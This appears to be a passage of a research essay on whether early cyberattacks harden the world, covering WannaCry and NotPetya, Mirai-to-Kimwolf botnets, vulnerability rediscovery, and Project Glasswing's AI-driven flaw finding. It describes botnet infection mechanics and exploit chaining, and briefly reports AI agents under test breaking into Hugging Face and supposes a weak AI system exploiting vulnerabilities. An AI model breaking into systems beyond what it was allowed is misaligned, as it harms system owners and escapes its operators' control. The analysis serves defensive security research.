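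Comparing companies that received the bad update would help settle whether patching after WannaCry limited the damage from NotPetya. For each company, investigators would need to know the share of computers it had patched by 27 June, the share it lost, and how easily an intruder could have stolen an administrator's account. If well-patched companies lost much less than others with equally exposed accounts, the patching limited the damage. If they lost about as much, it only closed a route the attacker didn't need. The company Microsoft described, which had patched 97 percent of its computers, fits the second possibility, but it is a single case, and Microsoft may have mentioned it because it was striking. Investigators could also count how many machines NotPetya took over by each method, although this is harder because it wiped the activity logs on the machines it infected.

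WannaCry left the world better off only if it also prevented more damage than it caused. On the rough estimates above, and counting only these two attacks, that requires that NotPetya would have cost at least $14 billion without WannaCry, and that the patching cut this by more than a quarter. That seems like a large reduction, since the patching blocked only one of the several ways NotPetya spread. The patches also kept protecting machines from later attackers who used EternalBlue, which may be the larger benefit.

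### What six weeks was too short for

A company can install a patch in days, but the measures that would have limited NotPetya take much longer. It has to divide its network into sections so that an intruder in one cannot reach the others, reduce the number of accounts with broad access, and keep backups out of an intruder's reach. NotPetya destroyed the systems that many victims were relying on for recovery. Some IT staff had to work from printed instructions because the server that held their recovery plan was also down.

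WannaCry had already exposed some of these weaknesses. In May, NHS staff turned to WhatsApp because their email was down, and NotPetya's victims did the same in June. WannaCry had publicly shown companies what could happen to them, but six weeks was evidently too little time for many to prepare.

Some organisations were not using defences that already existed. In September 2017 Microsoft reported that EternalBlue did not affect Windows 10, and that a Windows feature that lets only approved programs run had blocked NotPetya wherever owners had turned it on. WannaCry gave organisations a reason to adopt both, but a new operating system takes months to introduce, and NotPetya followed within weeks.

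Many firms did not hurry even after NotPetya. The software company 1E surveyed 400 IT professionals in the United States and found that only 13 percent of firms had sped up their move to Windows 10 because of WannaCry, according to Dark Reading's *Speed of Windows 10 Adoption Not Affected by WannaCry*. ITPro's *One year on from WannaCry* reported on a survey of 500 security workers in Britain a year after the attack. It found that 62 percent of firms had reviewed their security systems immediately after WannaCry, but only 31 percent had invested in new ones, and 66 percent of respondents said they had not improved how they managed patches. Both surveys relied on what staff said about their own employers.

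### Defences that came later

The NHS changed more than most. Its national bodies wrote to every trust, asking the board to confirm that staff had acted on all 39 security alerts issued between March and May 2017. NHS Digital built an online system for trusts to report that they had acted on an alert, which removed one of the main weaknesses from before the attack. The NHS also moved £21 million from existing IT budgets to protect major trauma centres.

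Some of this would have happened without WannaCry. Two official reviews had warned the Department of Health about cyber attacks in July 2016, and the National Audit Office notes that work to improve security was already under way. The department did not publish its formal response to those reviews until July 2017, two months after the attack. It told local bodies to replace unsupported software, or manage the risk from it, by April 2018. In 2019 about 2,300 NHS computers were still running Windows XP, according to *Ransomware*.

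Microsoft released a patch for Windows XP immediately after WannaCry. In June it issued further patches for old systems it no longer supported, which it rarely does. The US government announced sanctions in March 2018 over NotPetya and other Russian operations. Sanctions may deter some attackers, but they do not fix vulnerable computers.

The decline in machines vulnerable to EternalBlue has been large and lasting. *I Still WannaCry One Year Later* (Information Security Buzz, 2018) reported that WannaCry and its variants remained active for at least a year, during which Avast blocked more than 176 million attacks. But *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (Kopriva, 2022) reported that by July 2022 Shodan could find only 5,565 vulnerable machines reachable from the internet, down 94 percent from a month after WannaCry. Owners would have replaced many of the old machines in those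 five years anyway, and Shodan can't detect vulnerable machines inside company networks, where NotPetya did most of its damage.

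## Insecure home devices, from Mirai in 2016 to Kimwolf in 2026

Most of the companies that WannaCry frightened could install a patch, but owners of Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as home routers, security cameras and video recorders, often can't. Attackers have been breaking into these devices in much the same way since at least 2012. The devices are still not well protected, which suggests that early incidents don't automatically harden the world.

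### A protection racket for Minecraft servers

In the mid-2010s, large servers for the video game Minecraft earned substantial revenue, and some players flooded them with traffic to slow down opposing teams. Two young men, Paras Jha and Josiah White, founded ProTraf Solutions, a company that sold protection from these floods. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, reports in its history *Mirai and Its Heirs* that the pair also launched the attacks they offered to stop and rented out attack time to others. In 2016 they and a third man, Dalton Norman, built a botnet for the business and called it Mirai, Japanese for "the future".

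Mirai infected devices by guessing their passwords. Manufacturers shipped whole product lines with the same username and password, and many owners never changed them. An infected device contacted random internet addresses to find others that accepted logins through Telnet, an old system for controlling a machine over a network. When a device answered, Mirai tried ten username and password combinations from a list of 62. If a combination worked, Mirai sent the device's address and password to the operators' server, and a separate program installed Mirai on the new device.

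Mirai did not rely on a new flaw. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) names several predecessors. The Carna botnet infected about 420,000 devices through default passwords, and its operator used it to survey the internet in 2012. Another family, BASHLITE, used a short list of common passwords, most of which were also on Mirai's list. Carna was the kind of mild early attack that should lead to fixes if the hardening argument is right, yet four years later hundreds of thousands of devices still had the same weakness.

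Antonakakis and colleagues tracked Mirai with a network telescope, which recorded traffic sent to a block of 4.7 million internet addresses. Mirai's probes were easy to recognise because they carried the target's address where other programs put a random number. The botnet infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, doubling about every 75 minutes. This was slower than the earlier worms Code Red, which doubled in 37 minutes, and Blaster, which doubled in 9. By September 2016 Mirai had between 200,000 and 300,000 devices.

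On 21 September the operators aimed the Mirai botnet at the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who had been reporting on attacks for hire. The attack peaked at 623 gigabits per second and kept the site offline for nearly four days (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017).

### After the source code came out

On 30 September, nine days after that peak, one of the creators posted Mirai's source code on a hacking forum under the name Anna-Senpai. Over the next five months, Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests many separate operators. Some operators added passwords for more kinds of device, and others added new ways to break in. By mid-October the creators' own botnet had fallen behind two newer ones.

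One of the newcomers attacked Dyn on 21 October. Dyn ran part of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, so Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter became hard to reach. The attacker was probably targeting PlayStation's game network, which relied on Dyn, and disrupted the other sites by accident. In late November another variant began to exploit a flaw in the remote management of home routers. The number of infected devices briefly reached 600,000, and about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany lost their connection.

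The FBI traced Mirai to its three creators, who pleaded guilty and agreed to help investigators and researchers. By then, other people had the code. Censys notes that in early 2025 Mirai-type traffic was still the third most common kind of network flood seen by Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack. Poireault (2026) reported in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* that a new botnet built on the same framework turned up in August 2026.

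### A lock that lasts until the next restart

Competition between Mirai's copies is probably the closest internet equivalent to niche preemption in ecology. After infecting a device, Mirai shut down the Telnet program it had come in through and killed any rival malware it recognised. Operators also used their botnets to attack each other. Of the 484 control servers that Antonakakis and colleagues observed, 47 were targets of Mirai attacks.

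Mirai ran only in the device's working memory and deleted its own program file to avoid detection, so a restart erased it. But the device then started Telnet again with the same factory password. In October 2016, experts told KrebsOnSecurity (2016) that a restarted device could be reinfected within minutes.

A study by Griffioen and Christian Doerr, described in Griffioen's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022), measured this competition. In early 2018 they ran 7,500 honeypots, decoys set up to look like vulnerable devices, and recorded 300 million attempted break-ins from about 204,000 sources. A weakness in Mirai's random-number generator let them work out when each attacking device had been infected, so they could follow a device as it restarted and passed from one botnet to another.

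The researchers counted 39 variants. On an average day, about 27,200 devices became infected and about 26,800 stopped being infected, so the number of infected devices hardly changed. Of the new infections, 88.5 percent were on devices that somebody had already exploited. Most devices carried only one variant, but about 28,000, or one in seven, switched from one variant to another at least once.

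Devices that lost an infection were reinfected after 33 hours on average, and infections on routers lasted an average of only 12 hours. At those rates, a router that kept being reinfected would be under any botnet's control for little more than a quarter of the time. The estimate is rough because the 33-hour figure covers all kinds of device, but a botnet that is absent most of the time does little to protect a router from other attackers.

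The same botnet often reinfected a device after it restarted. Mirai's operators received a list of working passwords, and the same variant took an average of an hour and a half to reinfect a device. Larger botnets also found restarted devices sooner than smaller ones. Both advantages go to the attacker with the most resources, who in the hardening argument is usually the later one.

Even while an infection lasted, Mirai did not fully shut out rival variants. It looked for Telnet on two ports, the numbered connection points that programs listen on, but closed only one, so almost 9 percent of infected devices carried more than one variant at the same time. Some operators corrected the mistake, and many copied passwords from their rivals' lists. The competition selected for malware that was better at getting in and keeping others out, while the devices stayed the same.

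More encouragingly, Griffioen found that a large share of devices never caught another infection after losing one, probably because their owners had secured them. Each infected device also passed the infection to barely one other, so the botnets would have died out if their operators had not kept reinfecting devices from their own servers. Removing those servers might therefore shrink a botnet quickly, but only until somebody set up new ones.

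### Hajime, a botnet that only kept others out

Hajime appeared around the same time as Mirai and broke into many of the same devices, but its operator never used it to attack anyone in the years researchers watched it. *IoT Botnet Measurements* (Hesselman, Affinito and colleagues, 2025) quotes a message from Hajime's author: "Just a white hat, securing some systems." A white hat is a hacker with good intentions.

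*Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, 2019) is a detailed study of Hajime. On each device it infected, Hajime blocked four ports, including the main Telnet port and the one exploited in the Deutsche Telekom outage. This kept out most copies of Mirai for as long as the Hajime infection lasted. Unlike Welchia, which installed Microsoft's patch, Hajime blocked access to the vulnerability without fixing it.

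It also left open some of the routes it used to infect devices. By May 2018 it could enter some devices through their web pages and some video recorders through a port specific to them, and neither route was among the four it blocked. Its author added new exploits quickly. In March 2018 an exploit from leaked CIA tools roughly doubled the botnet from about 40,000 devices, with most of the growth coming within a day or two. In May it began to use two flaws in fibre-optic routers ten days after their disclosure, and it reached nearly 96,000 devices.

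Half of Hajime's infections lasted less than about five hours. In March 2018 its author added a way to survive restarts, and the typical lifetime then rose from 5.6 hours to 6.9, although a device that restarted with Hajime still on it may have counted as a new one. Even a permanent infection would have been unreliable protection, because Hajime's devices accepted updates from whoever held its signing key. The author, or anyone who stole the key, could have turned tens of thousands of protected devices into an ordinary botnet.

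### Who could fix the devices, and who pays

An infected camera usually keeps working, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. The cost falls on the target of the traffic flood, who has no dealings with the camera's owner or manufacturer. Suppose 300,000 cameras take part in an attack that costs its victim $3 million, or $10 per camera. Giving each camera its own password at the factory might have cost a few cents, but the manufacturer would have paid for it and the savings would have gone to the victim.

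An owner who does care can change a password or restart the device, but often can't repair its software. Censys explains that the software usually comes as a single signed file, so an owner can't replace one faulty part. Only the manufacturer can issue a new version, and it never does for discontinued products. The manufacturer may not know about the flaw, because it builds its products on software that came with the chip.

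Boa is a small web server program that its developers abandoned in 2005, but it still reaches new products through software that chip makers supply. In July 2026 Censys found more than 500,000 machines on the internet running Boa, including more than 82,000 with a camera attached.

Internet providers are sometimes better placed to act. Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers remotely and patched them soon after the November 2016 attack. It had a strong motive, since its own customers had lost their service. Telefónica Colombia had more Mirai infections than any other provider in September 2016, and five months later it had 98.5 percent fewer. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that some providers took action, but don't say what they did. Over the same period, infections at Telefónica de Argentina rose from about 100 to about 3,400.

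The German case comes closest to the predicted hardening, but it depended on one company that was able to repair the devices and had its own reason to do so. Most manufacturers of cheap cameras have no such reason, and most of their customers are unable to repair the cameras themselves.

### Laws for new devices

Legislation could give manufacturers a reason to secure their devices, but it has been slow. In August 2017 US senators introduced a bill to set minimum security standards for connected devices that the government buys. The bill stalled, and Congress didn't pass a successor until 2020. That law doesn't cover devices that households buy, and the Federal Communications Commission's security label for consumer devices is voluntary.

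Britain and the European Union have gone further. Since April 2024, British rules have required makers of consumer devices to avoid shared default passwords, say how long they will provide security updates, and give people a way to report flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, will also require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period of normally at least five years. Its main requirements are due to apply from December 2027, eleven years after the attack on Dyn.

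Mirai drew wide public attention to a known problem, so it probably contributed to these laws. But the laws mostly cover new products, and old cameras and routers can stay in use for years after their makers stop supporting them. Banning shared passwords also does little against malware that exploits other flaws, which botnet operators had turned to well before the British rules took effect.

### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the takedown of March 2026

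Aisuru, a botnet derived from Mirai, appeared in 2024. Its operators keep looking for new vulnerabilities in the software of routers and video recorders. By October 2025 it controlled about 300,000 devices and had outcompeted nearly every other botnet of its kind, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Earlier botnets had occupied such devices for years, but this did not stop Aisuru from spreading.

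In May 2025 Aisuru hit Krebs's website with 6.3 terabits per second, ten times the traffic of the 2016 attack. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) describes attacks that peaked at 29.7 terabits per second that October, nearly fifty times the 2016 figure. The sources included infected cloud servers, which have far faster connections than cameras.

Kimwolf, a variant of Aisuru for Android devices, became active that same month. It travelled through residential proxy networks, which relay traffic through other people's homes, so it could reach devices that a home router should have shielded. Once inside a home network, it looked for Android Debug Bridge, a tool that lets developers control a device and should never be open to strangers.

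On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had taken down control servers for Aisuru, Kimwolf and other botnets. In May the FBI announced the arrest of a Canadian man on charges of running Kimwolf.

Only 9 percent of Aisuru's known control servers stayed active after the takedown, but within four months the number of known servers was more than double its pre-takedown level. Censys warns that the count comes from a public database that relies on volunteers' reports, so some of the increase may reflect closer attention.

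Kimwolf seems to be gone, but Nokia's network security team, which took part in the takedown, reported that it had split into more than 20 competing botnets. Over the same period, the number of devices taking part in attacks on a given day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. The takedown may not have caused all of that rise, but it removed a dominant botnet without repairing the devices, and rivals were ready to take them over.

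Censys also counted devices that exposed Android Debug Bridge directly to the internet. The number fell by more than 500 just after the takedown, then returned to nearly its level from a year before the takedown. This count is a weak measure of how many devices Kimwolf could reach, since an outside scan misses those it reached through proxies. But the rebound suggests that few people permanently blocked this access.

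Later reports disagree about how much the takedown achieved. In June, CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported that the takedown had brought no improvement in Russia. In September, Woollacott's *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (2026) said law enforcement had had some effect but that attacks were more intense, partly because criminals had hijacked cloud servers. Cloudflare still stopped 18.2 million network floods between July and September (Divya, 2026, *Hackers Launch Over 18 Million DDoS Attacks in Three Months, Cloudflare Reports*), or one every 0.44 seconds.

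Very large attacks are now routine. *Терабит в секунду — это уже норма* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare counted more than 930 such attacks in half a year. *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the largest attack on the network of Arelion, an international carrier, reached 6.1 terabits per second. Arelion linked Aisuru to more than 500,000 devices. Each company sees only the traffic that crosses its own network, so Arelion's lower peak doesn't mean that attacks have shrunk since Cloudflare's measurement in October 2025.

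### Whether it would help to split the botnets up

Hesselman and colleagues quote Damian Menscher, a Google security engineer, who told KrebsOnSecurity in May 2025 that the internet would probably be better off if Aisuru's source code became public. He reasoned that more operators would then compete for a limited supply of vulnerable devices, and none would control enough for a record attack.

This argument has some merit. A website that can absorb 2 terabits per second will survive ten attacks of 1 terabit per second on different days, but not one attack of 10 terabits per second. Mirai's original botnet lost its lead within weeks after its code was released, and Nokia found that record-breaking attacks became less frequent after Kimwolf broke up.

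The same two cases also count against the idea. One of Mirai's new operators attacked Dyn three weeks after the release, and the total number of infected devices peaked about five weeks after the attack. In the 2026 case, if 8.5 million devices were split evenly among 20 botnets, each would have 425,000, more than Aisuru had in October 2025. The real split is surely uneven, and some of those devices may belong to unrelated botnets, but a fragment can evidently still be large. Even if the fragments were small, a split would probably hurt small websites, because a modest flood of traffic can take them offline and more people would be selling such attacks.

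Publishing the code would also reveal any exploits it contained, perhaps including some for flaws that have no patch. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has already found features borrowed from Aisuru in another botnet, TuxBot.

Nobody can withdraw code once it is public, but a split among operators helps only until one of them pulls ahead, as Aisuru's operator did by 2025.

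## Finding the flaws first, and Project Glasswing in 2026

Aisuru's operators kept finding new ways into home routers because few people were looking for the flaws on the owners' behalf. For more important software, defenders can search for vulnerabilities and fix them before anyone attacks. If they can find nearly all of them, the world can harden without a weak AI system breaking into anything first. That depends on whether vulnerabilities become scarcer as defenders fix them, and on whether defenders find the ones attackers would have used.

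### Whether the supply runs down

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla questioned whether finding and patching flaws makes software safer. He reasoned that if people were using up the flaws in a program, they should find fewer as it aged. From his data, he could not rule out that they kept finding flaws at the same rate for years. A constant rate would suggest that the program has so many flaws that patching removes only a small fraction of them.

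He also pointed out that publishing a flaw helps attackers harm owners who have not patched. Suppose attackers would do $1 million of damage after publication. If the flaw stayed unpublished and they found it themselves, they would do $4 million of damage before anyone noticed, and then the same $1 million afterward. The expected damage from staying silent is therefore $5 million multiplied by the chance that attackers find the flaw, so publishing is better only if that chance is above 20 percent. If the secret attack would do $100 million of damage instead, the threshold falls to about 1 percent. The case for silence is therefore weakest against attackers who could do great damage in secret, and those are the later attackers that the hardening argument is about.

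In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter looked for signs that vulnerabilities were running out in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have a reputation for taking security seriously. They traced each vulnerability reported over seven and a half years and fifteen versions back to the version that introduced it. Of these vulnerabilities, 62 percent had been there since the start of that period. It took more than two and a half years for the first half of these old flaws to be reported, but the rate of reports eventually fell. The decline began later and was slower than Ozment had predicted a year earlier, from less data, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*.

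A longer study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports the same conclusion. Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser, and found that both became more secure with age. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones did.

A falling rate of reports can mean that few flaws remain, or only that people have found most of what their methods can find. OpenBSD gives a reason to suspect the second. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it, and expert reviewers had missed it throughout most or all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied.

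New code also adds new flaws. In the earlier example of a company whose programmers add 30 flaws a year, the number of flaws settles at 30 divided by the share they remove each year. Removing 30 percent a year leaves 100 flaws, and removing 90 percent leaves about 33. To reduce the number much further, the programmers have to catch mistakes before release, which AI may make cheap enough to do routinely.

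### How often two people find the same flaw

Even in a program with thousands of flaws, defenders could protect people by fixing a few hundred if attackers tended to find the same ones. Rediscovery, which is when two parties independently find the same vulnerability, therefore matters as much as the total number of flaws.

The best evidence on secret flaws comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, obtained data on about 200 zero-day exploits from a private group and checked which of the flaws they used had since become public. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after the group found it. According to the news site CyberScoop, other people had discovered about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile after one year and 40 percent after 14 years.

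In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted flaws that more than one person had reported and found higher rates of 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9 percent for its Android phone software. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

The studies measured different things. In their RAND study, Ablon and Bogart could not count flaws that another attacker had found and kept secret, so their figure understates how often attackers' discoveries overlap. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people were searching at once, some of them for rewards. The RAND figure is closer to what matters here, which is how quickly an attacker's secret flaws become useless because other people discover them. By that measure, an attacker with 20 zero-days would lose about one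 in a year.

A low rate means that patching the flaws one party has found leaves most of another party's open. If an intelligence agency reported every flaw it knew about, a rival that had searched the same software could still use most of the flaws it had found. Similarly, an early weak AI system might clumsily exploit 50 vulnerabilities and cause all of them to be patched, while most of the 20 that a later attacker had collected stayed open.

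Separate searchers do sometimes find the same flaw. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that leaked passwords and encryption keys, went unnoticed for two years until a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other in 2014. In a 2004 exchange with Rescorla, Thor Lancelot Simon argued that people with experience in a field tend to think in similar ways, so they may find the same bugs. Rescorla did not think that followed. Simon's argument looks stronger now that some of the searchers are copies of the same AI model.

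### The arithmetic of twenty openings

Suppose defenders do far better than the 2017 rates and close 90 percent of the openings in some widely used software. A later attacker has found 20 openings, any one of which is enough for an attack, and there is a 90 percent chance that defenders have closed each one, independently of the others. On average, two of the 20 are still open, and the chance that defenders have closed them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

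| Share of openings closed | Left to the attacker, on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 12.7% | 17.5 | Practically zero |
| 50% | 10 | One in a million |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 97% | 0.6 | 54% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Most of the protection against this attacker comes from closing the last few percent of openings, which are probably also the hardest to find. By contrast, a weak attacker who knows only two openings is already shut out 81 percent of the time when defenders have closed 90 percent of all openings.

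Defenders' odds improve when an attack needs several flaws in sequence. Someone breaking into a phone may need one flaw to get into the browser, another to escape the browser's confinement and two more to take over the system. If the attacker's 20 flaws form five fixed chains of four, closing any one flaw breaks its chain. Defenders who close half of all flaws would then break all five chains 72 percent of the time. But if the attacker can combine flaws from different chains, so that any of five flaws works at each of the four stages, the attack still succeeds 88 percent of the time.

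### When both sides search with similar models

The independence assumption is doubtful if attackers and defenders use similar AI models, because each model spots some kinds of mistake better than others. Shared strengths and weaknesses can change the result completely, even if defenders still close 90 percent of the attacker's openings on average.

In the best case for defenders, the attacker's model has a 90 percent chance of finding only flaws that the defenders' model has already found, and a 10 percent chance of finding entirely different ones. The attacker then has no flaws left to exploit 90 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before. In the worst case, the attacker's model always finds 18 flaws that the defenders' model also finds and two that the defenders' model misses, so the attacker always has two openings. Defenders can guard against this by searching with several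 different models, but they can't test a model that only the attacker has.

Greater overlap also makes delay more dangerous. When rediscovery was rare, a flaw could wait in a software maker's queue for months, probably without anyone else knowing about it. If an attacker's model can find it too, someone may be using it while it waits.

Rediscovery seems to have become more common. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in the spring of 2026 that the team was seeing duplicate reports every day from people using slightly different tools, and that this had never happened before. OpenAI says its Codex Security tool independently identified the vulnerable code behind four of six flaws that the maintainer of dnsmasq, a small networking program, later fixed. That share is several times the rediscovery rates from 2017, although OpenAI presumably chose a favorable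 example.

Anthropic changed its own disclosure rules in response. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports a rising rate of rediscovery, though it gives no figure, and notes that the old rules assumed a flaw would stay private for months. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will normally wait 30 days before publishing serious ones and 45 days before publishing others, instead of 90 days for both. It will allow longer for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

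### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the clearest recent attempt to find flaws before attackers do. The company had found that its model Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

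Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and gave it to organisations that build or defend important software. The project's named partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services and Cisco, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. It had about 50 partners by late May. By early June it had added roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The title of the programmer Simon Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) suggests support for the restriction.

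Anthropic started Project Glasswing because of what it had observed its own model do in tests, not because of a disaster. The project is therefore good evidence that defenders can begin a large search for flaws without an early attack prompting them.

The restricted model's contribution is less certain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that the model's supposed superiority at finding vulnerabilities was "just not true".

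If they are right, the model mattered less for finding flaws than the publicity suggested, but fixing the flaws was more urgent, because attackers with ordinary models could have been finding many of them too. Those attackers would have lacked only the skill to exploit the difficult ones.

### From findings to fixes

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first weeks. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic put the total at 129,000 or more verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic expects the true figure to be at least five times higher, because only some of the partners answered its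 survey. Outsiders can't check these numbers because most partners have not published their findings, and a count of flaws found doesn't show how many the partners fixed.

Open-source software is free for anyone to inspect and use, and volunteers maintain much of it. As part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May, the model had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Independent security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They judged 90.6 percent to be real and 62.4 percent to be as serious as the model had estimated.

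Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: the 90-day period had only just begun, maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and they already had more work than they could do. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic lists its findings in a public ledger. The counts below cover flaws of every severity and come from the Cloud Security Alliance, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

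| 2026 | Possible flaws found | Marked as reported to maintainers | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 2,096 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 217 |

In the last two months covered by the table, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity, who follows the ledger for the security company, called this a staggering failure.

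That reading is too harsh, because Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches. Garrity searched public records and found 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marked as fixed. At the end of November, Anthropic reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Even by that count, maintainers had fixed only about 12 percent of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them, nearly eight months after the launch.

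Duplicates rose faster than findings, from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity had warned that other people would find and fix flaws while they waited, and he took the rise as confirmation. If he is right, the duplicates equal more than a fifth of the ledger's public entries, about the highest rate that Herr and colleagues found. But a single batch update could have added several months of duplicates, so the rise may have been less sudden than it looks.

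Checking and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Repairs went much faster when the people who found the flaws also owned the code. In three weeks, companies using a weaker Claude model patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. By contrast, volunteers who receive a stranger's report have to confirm the problem, design a repair that breaks nothing and publish it, often after a day's work at another job.

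Some of those repairs will fail or do harm. In open-source projects before AI tools became common, about 7 percent of security fixes did not completely remove the flaw, and nearly 5 percent damaged the software. AI speeds up the work, but The Hacker News cites research by two security companies showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

### What Mozilla, curl and the Linux kernel team report

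Mozilla, which makes Firefox, comes closest to the result that Glasswing's supporters hope for. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The two searches may also have differed in effort, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the new model. Mozilla can also remove a flaw from most users' computers within weeks, because it has paid security engineers and a browser that updates itself. The makers of the routers in the last section often can't remove flaws from their devices at all.

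The maintainers of curl, a program that moves data across the internet and runs on billions of devices, had a different experience. They received reports from a scanning service that Anthropic launched in October. The service sends AI findings to projects that ask for them, and no person checks the findings first. Of 34 published reports, the maintainers decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. They had not yet assessed the other nine.

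Garrity sees the curl maintainers' verdicts as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are real. The comparison isn't quite fair, because outside experts had reviewed the findings behind that percentage but not the curl reports. A report may also describe a real bug that doesn't endanger anyone. Curl is a small program that people have examined very thoroughly, so the absence of serious flaws could mean that most had already been found. Its maintainers still had to read 19 reports that led to no security fix.

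According to Tarreau, reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose over about two years from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in early 2026. At first the extra reports were mostly worthless AI text, but by then most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them. The increase began before Anthropic announced Glasswing, so the kernel would have received many of these reports anyway.

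Attackers have used few of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's work exposed. Garrity knew of two among his 442, one in the publishing software Ghost and one in the file server Rejetto. He concludes that the flaws were not very useful to attackers. They may also have gone unused because maintainers fixed them first. But most published vulnerabilities never lead to a known attack, so we would expect a low count under either explanation. To show that Glasswing prevented attacks, someone would need evidence that attackers were about to find these particular flaws, and nobody has published any.

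### Five months of warning

Anthropic meant the restricted release to give defenders a head start. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) estimate that it lasted about five months. By September the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and which can also build complete exploits on its own. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI, but the US government's AI standards centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber work.

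A skilled private attacker may not have been as far behind. In July, two months before the government's assessment, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Mozilla repaired a browser in five months, but the open-source ledger recorded only 202 fixes in that time. Anthropic has tried to help with the remaining flaws. The Next Web's August report *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes $35 million in credits for open-source security work. That month, Anthropic also began showing business customers what a stronger model, Mythos 5, found in their code, without giving them the model. It has said it will shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches.

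Each patch also starts a second race, between owners who install it and attackers who study it. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. For 2025 it estimated minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch. That average includes zero-days, which are flaws exploited before a patch exists, so it does not measure how quickly attackers turn a published fix into an attack. For open-source software, attackers may not need to wait for the announcement, because maintainers often post the corrected code publicly weeks earlier.

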